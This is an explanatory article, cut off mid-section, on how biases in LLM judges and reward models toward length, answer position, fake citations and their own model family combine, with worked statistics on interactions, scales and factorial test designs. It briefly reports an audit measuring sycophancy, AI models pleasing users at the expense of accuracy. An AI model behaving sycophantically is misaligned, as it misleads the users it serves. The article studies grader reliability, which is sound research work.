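# Do the Biases of Automated Graders Add Up or Interact?

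## What automated graders do and how their biases are measured

An automated grader is a model that scores or compares pieces of text, usually answers written by other models. Developers use graders to rank chatbots, pick the better of two drafts and provide the training signal for new models, because paying people to read that many answers is too expensive. The most familiar kind is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that is given a question, one or more answers and an instruction to evaluate them. Graders agree with people fairly often, but their grades also shift with features of the answer or the prompt that should not count. Such a feature is called a cue, and a systematic shift in response to it is called a bias. The four biases that recur in the literature concern an answer's length, its position in the prompt, the authorities it cites, and whether the grader's own model or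 model family wrote it.

All four cues can appear in a single judgement. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. One answer gives the right number of days in two sentences. The other is vaguer, runs to 300 words, repeats its advice three times in different words and cites a food-safety handbook that does not exist. The grader picks the longer answer, which also comes from the grader's own model family and appears first in the prompt.

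Suppose someone had tested this grader beforehand, one cue at a time, and found that first place raises an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, padding by 6, a citation by 5 and shared family by 7. If the long answer would have won 30% of the time without its cues, adding these effects gives it a 56% chance with all four, which turns a clear loss into a likely win. The four measurements are just as compatible with a joint effect of 10 points, or of 40, because no test combined two cues. The tests therefore could not have detected an interaction, in which one cue changes the effect of another.

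### Scoring, comparing and reward models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use an LLM judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, which largely explains why the practice spread.

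Pairwise comparison suits leaderboards and the collection of preference data. Scoring is more practical when there are many candidates, and some designs combine the two. Judges can also be part of larger systems. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes software agents in which a judge ranks candidate patches before they are compiled or run. The judge may also decide whether a patch goes forward or to a human reviewer, so a biased verdict changes what the agent does next.

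A reward model is another kind of grader, trained on records of which of two answers people preferred. It gives each answer a single score, with no explanation. Developers use these scores to train other models, rewarding them for answers that score well. To compare two answers, developers usually convert the difference between their scores into the probability that one is preferred, using an S-shaped curve on which equal scores give 50%. A reward model typically reads each answer alone, so it can't favour an answer for being shown first or second. It also writes no answers of its own, so self-preference can only mean a preference for text from related models. Padding and citations can sway it as they sway a judge.

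### The standard test of each bias

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, a tester shows the grader two answers in both orders and counts how often it picks the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues ran a hard version of this test, using pairs of nearly alike answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and all three tended to favour the first answer. Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the label "Assistant A", which this test doesn't separate from position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of pairs in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%.

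A judge may also reverse its verdict at random when the two answers are swapped. But if the noise is independent between the two verdicts and the same for both orders, it can reverse at most half of them on average, the rate at which two fair coin tosses disagree. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and in 78.8% for Gemma, so order must have caused a good part of those reversals.

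Verbosity bias is a change in the grade caused by length that adds no value. Testers measure it by lengthening an answer without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and pasted the new version in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the longer answer higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests authority bias by attaching a fake citation to an answer and checking whether the grader's verdict changes. A model invents the citation, which can be a book, a web address or a quotation. The verdict stayed the same in 66.2% of cases for ChatGPT and 86.5% for Claude-3.5, and web addresses changed it least. Because the citations are fake and sometimes implausible, a grader that marks an answer down for one may be right to do so.

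Self-preference bias is the hardest of the four to measure, because a good model may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. They drew no conclusion because they had so little data. Later researchers have tried several ways to control for answer quality.

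One method is to use outside judges as a yardstick. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the majority view of three other models as the "gold" verdict and subtracted the gold win rate from the one the judge gave itself. This correction can reverse a finding. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave them but lower than the gold figure of 54.5%. Qwen therefore underrated its own answers relative to the gold verdict, though a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that it favored them.

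Awuni and colleagues measured same-family bias by keeping the candidate family fixed and changing the judge. For example, they compared the support Qwen's answers got from a Qwen judge with the support they got from the other three judges. All four families showed a same-family advantage, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The more obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but that difference tracked answer quality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all.

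In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) address another confound. A judge that could not solve a problem may be guessing when it grades solutions to that problem, and some guesses will favor its own wrong answer. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one by another model and compared the judge's preference for each. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its own worse answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the reported results lost statistical significance.

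Newer models still prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each, with the models' names hidden. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of measure matters a good deal. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, because a strict grader can give every answer low marks and still rank its own near the top. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no blind self-preference on a task where judges scored selections instead of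 written prose, which suggests that writing style accounts for much of the effect.

### Large catalogues, one cue at a time

Ye and colleagues gathered twelve biases into a benchmark called CALM. Besides the four above, it covers claims of majority support, famous model names, irrelevant remarks, flawed reasoning, emotional tone, group identity, step-by-step prompting and knowing that an answer is a revision. Most of its tests apply one change to a pair of answers and record the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same. Ye and colleagues tested six judges from 2024. When the order of the answers was swapped, the rate ranged from 56.6% for ChatGPT to 83.2% for Claude-3.5. When an answer was padded, it ranged from 88.4% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct to 97.7% for GPT-4o.

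A robustness rate doesn't show the direction of a bias, so a grader that favors citations and one that penalizes them can get the same rate. CALM's self-preference measure has the same flaw because it takes an absolute value. ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than other models did (5.21 versus 5.72), and CALM reports this as an error rate of 8.91%.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran nine of CALM's tests in October 2026 on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer in one pass. These models write no text, so they are far cheaper than judges that explain themselves. The researchers fixed two weaknesses in the original tests. First, they subtracted the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is sent again, which matters for an unsteady judge. Qwen3.8-27B changed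 14.8% of its verdicts after an order swap but about 9% on plain repetition, so only about 6% count as position bias. Second, they added padding and citations to the better answer as well as to the worse one.

Position bias changed 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 for the LLM judges of 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. For the typed decision models, it changed 8 to 24 per 100. Five of these models favoured the answer in second place and three did not. A model can also be more susceptible to a bias than the model it is built on. Being told that a majority favoured an answer changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 for two typed models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6 for Qwen.

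Authority bias changed direction between graders. A fake citation on the worse answer raised that answer's share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts by 12 percentage points, but lowered it by 13 points with GPT-4o, 19 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 36 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Padding also helps an answer with some graders and hurts it with others. The direction of a bias determines whether it does visible harm. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 59% of the time without fake citations, 94% when they were on the worse answer and 27% when they were on the better one. A test that put citations only on the worse answer and counted only lost accuracy would have missed this bias.

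Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models. In most tests, they added a cue to the worse answer or removed it from the better one. They counted how many correct verdicts turned wrong. Adding length overturned 73.8% of correct verdicts for Auto-J-13B, an LLM fine-tuned for judging, and between 12.5% and 38.2% for the reward models.

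How easily a cue changes a grader's verdict also depends on the pair of answers. In most tests of the typed decision models, a cue flipped 30% of verdicts when the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% when that probability was above 0.9. Rates measured on near-identical answers, as in Zheng and colleagues' order test, will therefore overstate how often verdicts flip when one answer is plainly better.

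All three catalogues vary one cue at a time by design. Zhou and colleagues also limited the difference in length between paired answers so that length would not affect the tests of other biases. Zhao and colleagues isolated single cues in the same way for judges of code. This is sound practice for measuring a main effect, the average change in the grade when one cue is present, but it does not settle the rice example. Based on the published tests, we would expect GPT-6.1 Sol to show almost no effect from first place, a slight penalty for padding and a heavy one for the citation. Lukassen and colleagues did not test self-preference, and the nearest figure, for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, is measured in rank positions. There is no obvious way to add places in a ranking of eight to changes in a share of verdicts.

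### Activations, directions and steering vectors

Those tests examine a grader from the outside, but a researcher who can run the model directly can also examine the numbers inside it. A language model processes text in layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). An activation usually has thousands of entries, but one with only two, such as (2, 1), can be drawn as a point on graph paper, two units across and one up. A direction is an arrow of length one on the same paper. Multiplying the matching entries of the activation and the direction, then adding the products, gives how far the activation extends along that direction. If the direction (1, 0) tracks padding, the reading is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Researchers often find such a direction by averaging the activations over padded texts and subtracting the average over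 the same texts without padding.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activation while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Adding three units of the padding direction, (1, 0), moves the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 1) and raises the padding reading from 2 to 5. Subtracting two units from the original activation instead lowers the reading to 0. Researchers have to test whether the grade changes too, because a direction can track padding without influencing the verdict. Steering along one direction can also change the reading on another. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracks citations. Its reading starts at 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and adding the three units of padding raises it to 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8. The increase is 1.8 because the two directions overlap by 0.6, and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the citation direction were (0, 1), at right angles to the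 padding direction, its reading would have stayed at 1.

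## What it means for two biases to add or to interact

Finding out whether two cues interact takes four measurements, one for each combination of the cues. Let Y00 be the average grade of an answer with neither cue, Y10 its grade with only the first, Y01 its grade with only the second, and Y11 its grade with both. The interaction is:

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

The interaction between two cues is their joint effect, Y11 − Y00, minus the sum of their separate effects, (Y10 − Y00) + (Y01 − Y00). It also equals (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00), the effect of the first cue when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. Swapping the cues gives the same number, so we can't tell from it which cue changes the effect of the other. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, call a positive result super-additive and a negative one sub-additive. A result of zero means the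 effects are additive.

In the rice example, the long answer would win 30% of the time without its cues, and padding and a fake citation would separately add 6 and 5 percentage points. Those figures fit the first four of these five invented graders:

| Grader | Neither cue | Padding only | Citation only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 30% | 36% | 35% | 41% | 0 |
| Sub-additive | 30% | 36% | 35% | 38% | −3 |
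| Super-additive | 30% | 36% | 35% | 47% | +6 |
| Reversing | 30% | 36% | 35% | 32% | −9 |
| Additive, with opposite effects | 30% | 36% | 24% | 30% | 0 |

Testing one cue at a time cannot distinguish the first four graders. The last grader adds 6 points for padding and subtracts 6 for the fake citation, whether or not the other cue is present. Its biases therefore don't interact, but they cancel when an answer has both cues. A tester who compared only the plain answer with the fully cued one would find no bias, even though the grader is biased by 6 points on every answer with just one cue. Biases can also cancel in a pairwise comparison if the grader rewards both cues but one answer has the padding and the other has the citation.

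The sign of the interaction is easy to misread when both cues lower the grade. If padding lowers an answer's grade by 4 points, a citation lowers it by 10 and the two together lower it by 11, the formula gives +3. Under the convention, that is super-additive, although the combined penalty is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Publishing all four averages avoids the confusion.

An interaction also makes "the effect of padding" ambiguous. With the super-additive grader, padding adds 6 points to an answer without a citation and 12 to an answer with one. The main effect is the average, 9, whereas a test of padding alone would give 6. Gelman (2023) notes in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that either definition can be reasonable as long as the researcher says which one they are using. Statistical software can also report different values depending on how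 the cues are coded. If an absent cue is −1 and a present one is +1, the reported main effect is half the difference in average grades, and the reported interaction is a quarter of the value that the formula gives.

### Percentages and log-odds

The formula works for any numerical grade, but whether two biases add or interact depends on the units. Judges that choose between two answers produce win rates, and a win rate has little room to rise as it nears 100%. Log-odds have no such limit. The log-odds of a choice is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). The same S-shaped curve converts the difference between two reward-model scores into a probability, so that difference is already a log-odds.

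Now take a grader for which padding and a citation each add exactly 1 to the log-odds, whatever the answer and whatever other cues it has. On the log-odds scale this grader is perfectly additive. Its choice probabilities depend on where the answer starts:

| Starting log-odds | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
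| −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | +0.08 |

The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. Starting from even odds, the first cue raises the probability by 23 percentage points and the second by only 15, which looks sub-additive. Starting from log-odds of −2, the first raises it by 15 and the second by 23, which looks super-additive. A researcher who tested this grader on evenly matched answers would therefore contradict one who gave the cues to clearly worse answers, even though both calculated correctly. Many published tests put the cue on the worse answer, so a similar test with two cues could appear to show super-additive biases in a grader whose biases simply add in log-odds.

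The sign of an interaction can also flip between scales in real data. VanderWeele and Knol use a lung cancer study in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points higher than addition predicts. But smoking alone multiplies the baseline risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone multiplies it by 6.1, so multiplication predicts a factor of about 53, and the observed factor is 41. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol add that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. The question of whether two biases interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

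The prediction also depends on the scale used to add the effects. In the rice example, adding the four effects as percentage points raised the long answer's predicted win rate from 30% to 56%. Adding them as log-odds gives 58%. The gap is much larger when the same four cues appear on an answer that would otherwise win only 3% of the time. Adding percentage points then predicts 29%, while adding log-odds predicts 9%. Testing the cues on answers of very different quality would show which rule describes the grader better.

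Which scale is right depends partly on the purpose. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data on a company's mentoring programme. Mentoring cut the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The drop was larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers in log-odds. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor the on-site group. Similarly, a leaderboard operator who wants to know how many verdicts a padded, cited answer will gain should use percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether the grader handles the two cues separately has more reason to use log-odds or raw reward scores, though the grader may not combine cues on either scale.

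Some interactions remain under any reasonable change of scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory experiments. Psychologists measured the probability of a correct answer but wanted to draw conclusions about the information stored in memory, and they didn't know the exact curve connecting the two. A researcher who knows only that the curve always rises, or that it is S-shaped, can interpret just the interactions in which the order of the results changes. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call the others removable because some order-preserving change of scale would make them disappear.

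The sub-additive and super-additive graders in the first table have removable interactions, but the reversing grader does not. A citation raises an unpadded answer from 30% to 35% and lowers a padded one from 36% to 32%, and stretching the scale cannot turn a fall into a rise. Such reversals are rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. Many of the rest were borderline cases, in which one factor seemed to have no effect under one condition. A grader that responds to citations only in padded answers would fall into that group. Claiming that its interaction is nonremovable would require showing that citations have no effect in unpadded answers, and a test that fails to find an effect doesn't show that.

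### Ceilings, thresholds and squared error

Numerical scores can make additive biases look sub-additive, because the scale has a maximum. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, an answer deserves an 8, and padding and a citation each add 1.5 points. With either cue alone, the answer gets 9.5. With both, it would get 11 if the biases added, but the judge can give only 10, so the formula yields 10 − 9.5 − 9.5 + 8 = −1 instead of 0.

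Many judges work close to that limit. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judge models to score pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. The preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected ones between 7 and 8. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, Qwen3-235B-A22B put most of its scores near 10, while GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale. Even if these two judges had identical biases, Qwen's would look more sub-additive.

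Researchers can check for a ceiling effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines whether earlier scores influence a judge's new ones on a five-point scale. The shifts were downward and, before statistical adjustment, tended to be larger near the top of the scale. The average shift was still −0.227 points in cases away from the ceiling, so the ceiling could not fully explain the shifts. A study of two cues could also repeat its analysis on answers whose scores have room to rise.

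Another remedy is to calculate the score from the model's probabilities instead of using the single number the judge writes. Girrbach and colleagues multiplied each possible rating by the probability the model gave it and added the results. The resulting fractional scores break many ties, but they still can't exceed 10, so this method reduces the ceiling effect without removing it. Rohrer and Arslan recommend statistical models that treat a top score as "this much or more", or that treat ratings as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them.

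Converting scores to a common range does not reliably make them comparable. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had GPT-5-mini score identical answers on thirteen scales and converted every result to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 93.3 with a scale from 0 to 10, 4.1 points lower than with a five-point scale. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the two scales differed by only 0.3 points. Two studies that use different scales may therefore produce different results for the size of a bias, or for an interaction, even after converting their scores.

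Judges may also skip parts of a scale. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Four judges scored a sample of the responses on a five-point scale, with instructions that described only levels 1, 3 and 5. Each judge gave a 2 or a 4 in fewer than 4% of its votes, so the scale effectively had three points. Suppose the score jumps from 3 to 5 once a judge's underlying impression passes 4, and each of two cues adds 0.6 to that impression. An answer that starts at 3.0 gets a 3 with either cue alone and a 5 with both, an interaction of +2. An answer that starts at 3.6 gets a 5 with either cue or both, an interaction of −2.

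Pass-or-fail verdicts are the extreme case. In Keough's audit, a vote counted as a failure if the judge scored compliance with the request above 3, and the majority of three votes decided the verdict. The verdict was a failure for 6% of moderately sycophantic responses and 96% of severely sycophantic ones. The cut-off must explain most of that jump, because the three votes were unanimous about 98% of the time. Voting matters more when a judge is unsure. If each of three independent votes goes to an answer with probability p, the majority goes to it with probability 3p² − 2p³. This formula turns the earlier probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 into 0.50, 0.82 and 0.96. The apparent interaction grows from −0.08 to −0.18, although the grader still adds 1 to the log-odds for each cue.

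Many of the catalogues of biases report counts of reversed verdicts, in which a cue registers only if it is strong enough to reverse a verdict. Two cues that are each too weak to do so may reverse a verdict together, and the count would then show no effect for either cue alone and a large effect for the pair.

Two biases that add in the score still interact in the squared error. If one shifts a score by a and the other by b, the squared error with both is (a + b)², which equals a² + b² + 2ab. The cross term, 2ab, is the interaction. Suppose padding adds 1 point and a citation adds 2. The squared errors are 1 and 4 separately but 9 together, which is 4 more than their sum. If the citation instead subtracts 2 points, the squared error with both is 1, which is 4 less than the sum.

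*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this cross term in a study of how well people and language models estimate a group's opinions. The paper distinguishes a bias in whom the estimator has in mind from a bias in how the estimator turns that picture into a number. It calls the error "super-additive" when both biases point the same way. That is correct for squared error, but in the paper's equations the average bias is still the sum of the two parts. The same finding about graders would therefore not show that one bias strengthens the other.

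### Cues that occur together

Answers that cite sources also tend to be long. This correlation between cues is a property of the answers and differs from an interaction, which is a property of how the grader judges them. Correlated cues can make a grader appear to have a bias that it lacks. Suppose a grader ignores citations but gives long answers a win rate 10 percentage points higher. If 80% of the answers with citations are long, compared with 30% of those without, the answers with citations will have a win rate 5 points higher, and the grader will appear to favor citations in a simple comparison of the two groups.

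Keough's audit shows how hard such a pattern is to interpret. In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer ones received higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.178. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings agree.) The correlation was positive in six of the audit's seven prompt categories, including 0.548 where the user claimed expertise or authority and 0.510 where the user proposed something unethical. In the seventh, where the user demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, it was −0.163.

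The judges may have counted length itself as a sign of sycophancy, or the longer responses may really have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. Keough did not control for length and says that the data cannot show which explanation is right. In one category the correlation was negative, and the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. This is evidence against a bias towards length as the only cause, because that bias alone would produce a positive correlation in every category. Even so, the judges could have raised their sycophancy scores slightly for length in every category, with the content of the short responses outweighing that effect in this one.

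Differences in what the long and short responses contained would produce the same change of sign, so the change doesn't show that length and type of prompt interact inside the judges. A correlation depends on how much length varies and on everything else that moves the scores, as well as on the effect of each sentence. A correlation of 0.548 therefore doesn't mean that an extra sentence raised the score three times as much as a correlation of 0.178 would imply. Rohrer and Arslan warn about this confusion and advise researchers who want to know the size of an effect to compare slopes, the change in the outcome for each unit of the cue. For graders, an experiment that controls length is a better solution. Keough recommends holding length fixed by design. Adding padding to the same response would measure the effect of length directly.

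### A full test of four cues

A factorial design removes the correlation between cues by testing every combination equally often. Four cues with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. In the rice example, the advice from the long answer would appear in padded or concise form, with or without the citation, in first or second place, and written by a model from the judge's family or from another one. The competing answer would stay the same throughout.

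A researcher can estimate sixteen quantities from sixteen cell averages: the overall average, four main effects, six interactions between pairs of cues, four interactions among three cues, and one among all four. A three-way interaction is the amount by which a pair's interaction changes when a third cue is present. For example, padding and a citation might be additive when the answer comes first but sub-additive when it comes second. Testing one cue at a time fills only five of the sixteen cells (the plain answer and the four answers with a single cue), which leaves all eleven interactions unmeasured. When a reward model scores each answer alone, position can't vary, so eight cells are enough.

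Running only half of the sixteen cells saves money, but some effects can then no longer be estimated separately. In the usual half design, the interaction of padding with citation can't be distinguished from the interaction of position with family. This is acceptable only if there is good reason to think that one of these interactions is close to zero.

Estimating an interaction precisely also takes far more data than estimating a main effect. Suppose a researcher collects N independent judgements, divided equally among the cells, and the grades within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. A main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the judgements. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. A two-way interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the judgements, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4))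 = 4σ/√N, twice as large.

If the interaction is half the size of the main effect and its standard error is twice as large, its ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so restoring the ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many. For example, padding might raise an answer's win rate by 7.5 percentage points if the answer has no citation and by 4.5 if it has one. The main effect is the average, 6 points, and the interaction is the difference, −3 points. For win rates near 50%, the standard deviation of a single judgement (σ) is about 0.5. At the 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the main effect then takes about 2,200 judgements, and the same chance of detecting the interaction takes about 35,000.

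A study that stopped at 2,200 would have about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Gelman points out that when such a study does find a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times the true value. Published interactions from small studies of graders are therefore likely to be exaggerated, and a failure to find one is weak evidence that the biases add.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The factor is 4 if the two are equal and 1 if the interaction is twice as large. The planning table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a guide for medical researchers, shows the same pattern. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 participants to detect an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

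Language models make large samples much cheaper than they are in medicine, and 35,000 judgements is realistic. Independent questions are harder to get. Keough's audit contained 8,830 responses, but they came from only 350 prompts, repeated across models and instructions. Responses to the same prompt resembled one another, so the data carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. Putting each question through all sixteen cells removes differences in difficulty between questions from the comparison, but it does not show whether the result would hold for other questions.

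If a researcher tests eleven interactions, none of them real, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 43% chance of at least one significant result. Naming the interactions of interest in advance can limit this problem. Domingue and colleagues (2022) show that a mismatch between the outcome's scale and the statistical model can also produce spurious interactions. A larger sample does not remove them and makes them look more certain.

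### Authorship and its label

Researchers can easily assign padding, citations and order at random, because they can apply them to any answer. The effect of authorship is harder to isolate, because another model's answer also differs in length, style and mistakes. A grader might respond more strongly to a citation in answers from its own model family simply because those answers are shorter.

Rohrer and Arslan simulated an experiment in which a third variable produced a misleading interaction. A randomly assigned stress-reduction programme seemed to help neurotic people more, with an interaction of 0.38. The programme actually worked better for women, who were also more neurotic on average. Adding gender to the analysis as an ordinary control only reduced the interaction to 0.33. It fell to −0.02 when the analysis also let the programme's effect differ between men and women. A study that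 crosses citations with authorship has the same weakness. Controlling for answer length, quality and style is not enough unless the analysis also lets the effect of a citation vary with each of them.

By contrast, researchers can easily randomise what they tell the judge about the author. But a label such as "your own answer" is itself a cue, and a judge may respond to it whoever wrote the text. If every label is true, no analysis can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Researchers therefore have to include false labels, so that the judge sees both its own work and another model's work under each label. Chae and colleagues did this with ten judges, using sets of story elements that the models had selected from a fixed list instead of text that they had written. Treating the label as a fifth cue doubles the full design to 32 cells and raises the number of pairs of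 cues from six to ten. A condition with no label is also needed to tell whether "your own" raises the grade or "another model's" lowers it, and this brings the total to 48 cells.

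## The additive view: each bias is a separate term

A 48-cell experiment is unnecessary if the biases simply add. In the additive view, a grade equals the quality of the answer plus one term for each bias. For a judge that chooses between answers A and B, such a model might be:

log-odds of choosing A = quality difference + b₁ × length difference + b₂ × position + b₃ × citation + b₄ × family

Each coefficient b is the amount the log-odds change when one cue changes by one unit and everything else stays the same. Ten cues need only ten coefficients. If every combination of cues could behave differently, there would also be 1,013 interactions to estimate. Every judgement helps to estimate every coefficient, so a few thousand judgements may be enough. A researcher who knows a cue's coefficient can also subtract its term to estimate the grade the answer would have received without that cue.

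Small biases should approximately add, even if the grader combines cues in a complicated way, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. This argument fails for large biases and for graders that react sharply at a threshold.

An additive model also expresses all biases in one unit, which the catalogues of single biases do not. *Polyrating* (2024) uses rating points, as in chess. With LLM judges, position added about 38 points to a model's rating and length about 48. If the two add, a model that benefits from both gains about 86 points, which on the usual chess scale gives it a 62% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent. That total is a prediction that only a test of both cues together could confirm.

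### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known additive correction comes from AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard in 2024. It gave each model 805 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. A model's win rate was the average of the probabilities the judge returned for these comparisons. Length had a large effect on the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

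Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They modelled each verdict as a sum of three terms:

log-odds = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality between the two models. The instruction term accounts for differences in how hard tasks are for the baseline, which matter more for some opponents than others. Tanh is nearly proportional to small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones, so extra length has diminishing returns. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect.

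The researchers first estimated the difficulty of every instruction from all the models together. They then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard would not change the old results. For 128 models, the formula has 1,189 coefficients, far fewer than the 103,040 judgements. Finally, they set the length term to zero, converted the remaining log-odds to a probability for each instruction and averaged the probabilities.

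In an invented comparison, the model and instruction terms sum to −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the log-odds are 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

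The length term can also absorb real differences in quality that correlate with length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the correction treated the losses as an effect of shortness and raised it to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the inflated rate to 12.2%.

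The formula has no term for an interaction between length and another bias. The researchers note that other biases could be added as extra features, which would give each its own term but still no interactions. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, so position should average out. However, φ can differ between the evaluated models, which amounts to an interaction between length and authorship. If the judge rewarded length more in answers from models in its own family, φ would tend to be higher for those models. It would also be higher if their longer answers were better, so the coefficients alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

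### Bayesian models of graders

*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the regression approach to many biases and several kinds of grade. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, which appears to be an earlier version, give the formulas. (This is Magda Dubois of the UK AI Security Institute; Yann Dubois led the AlpacaEval work.) Their method is a Bayesian generalised linear model. "Bayesian" here means that it produces a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single estimate. The general form is:

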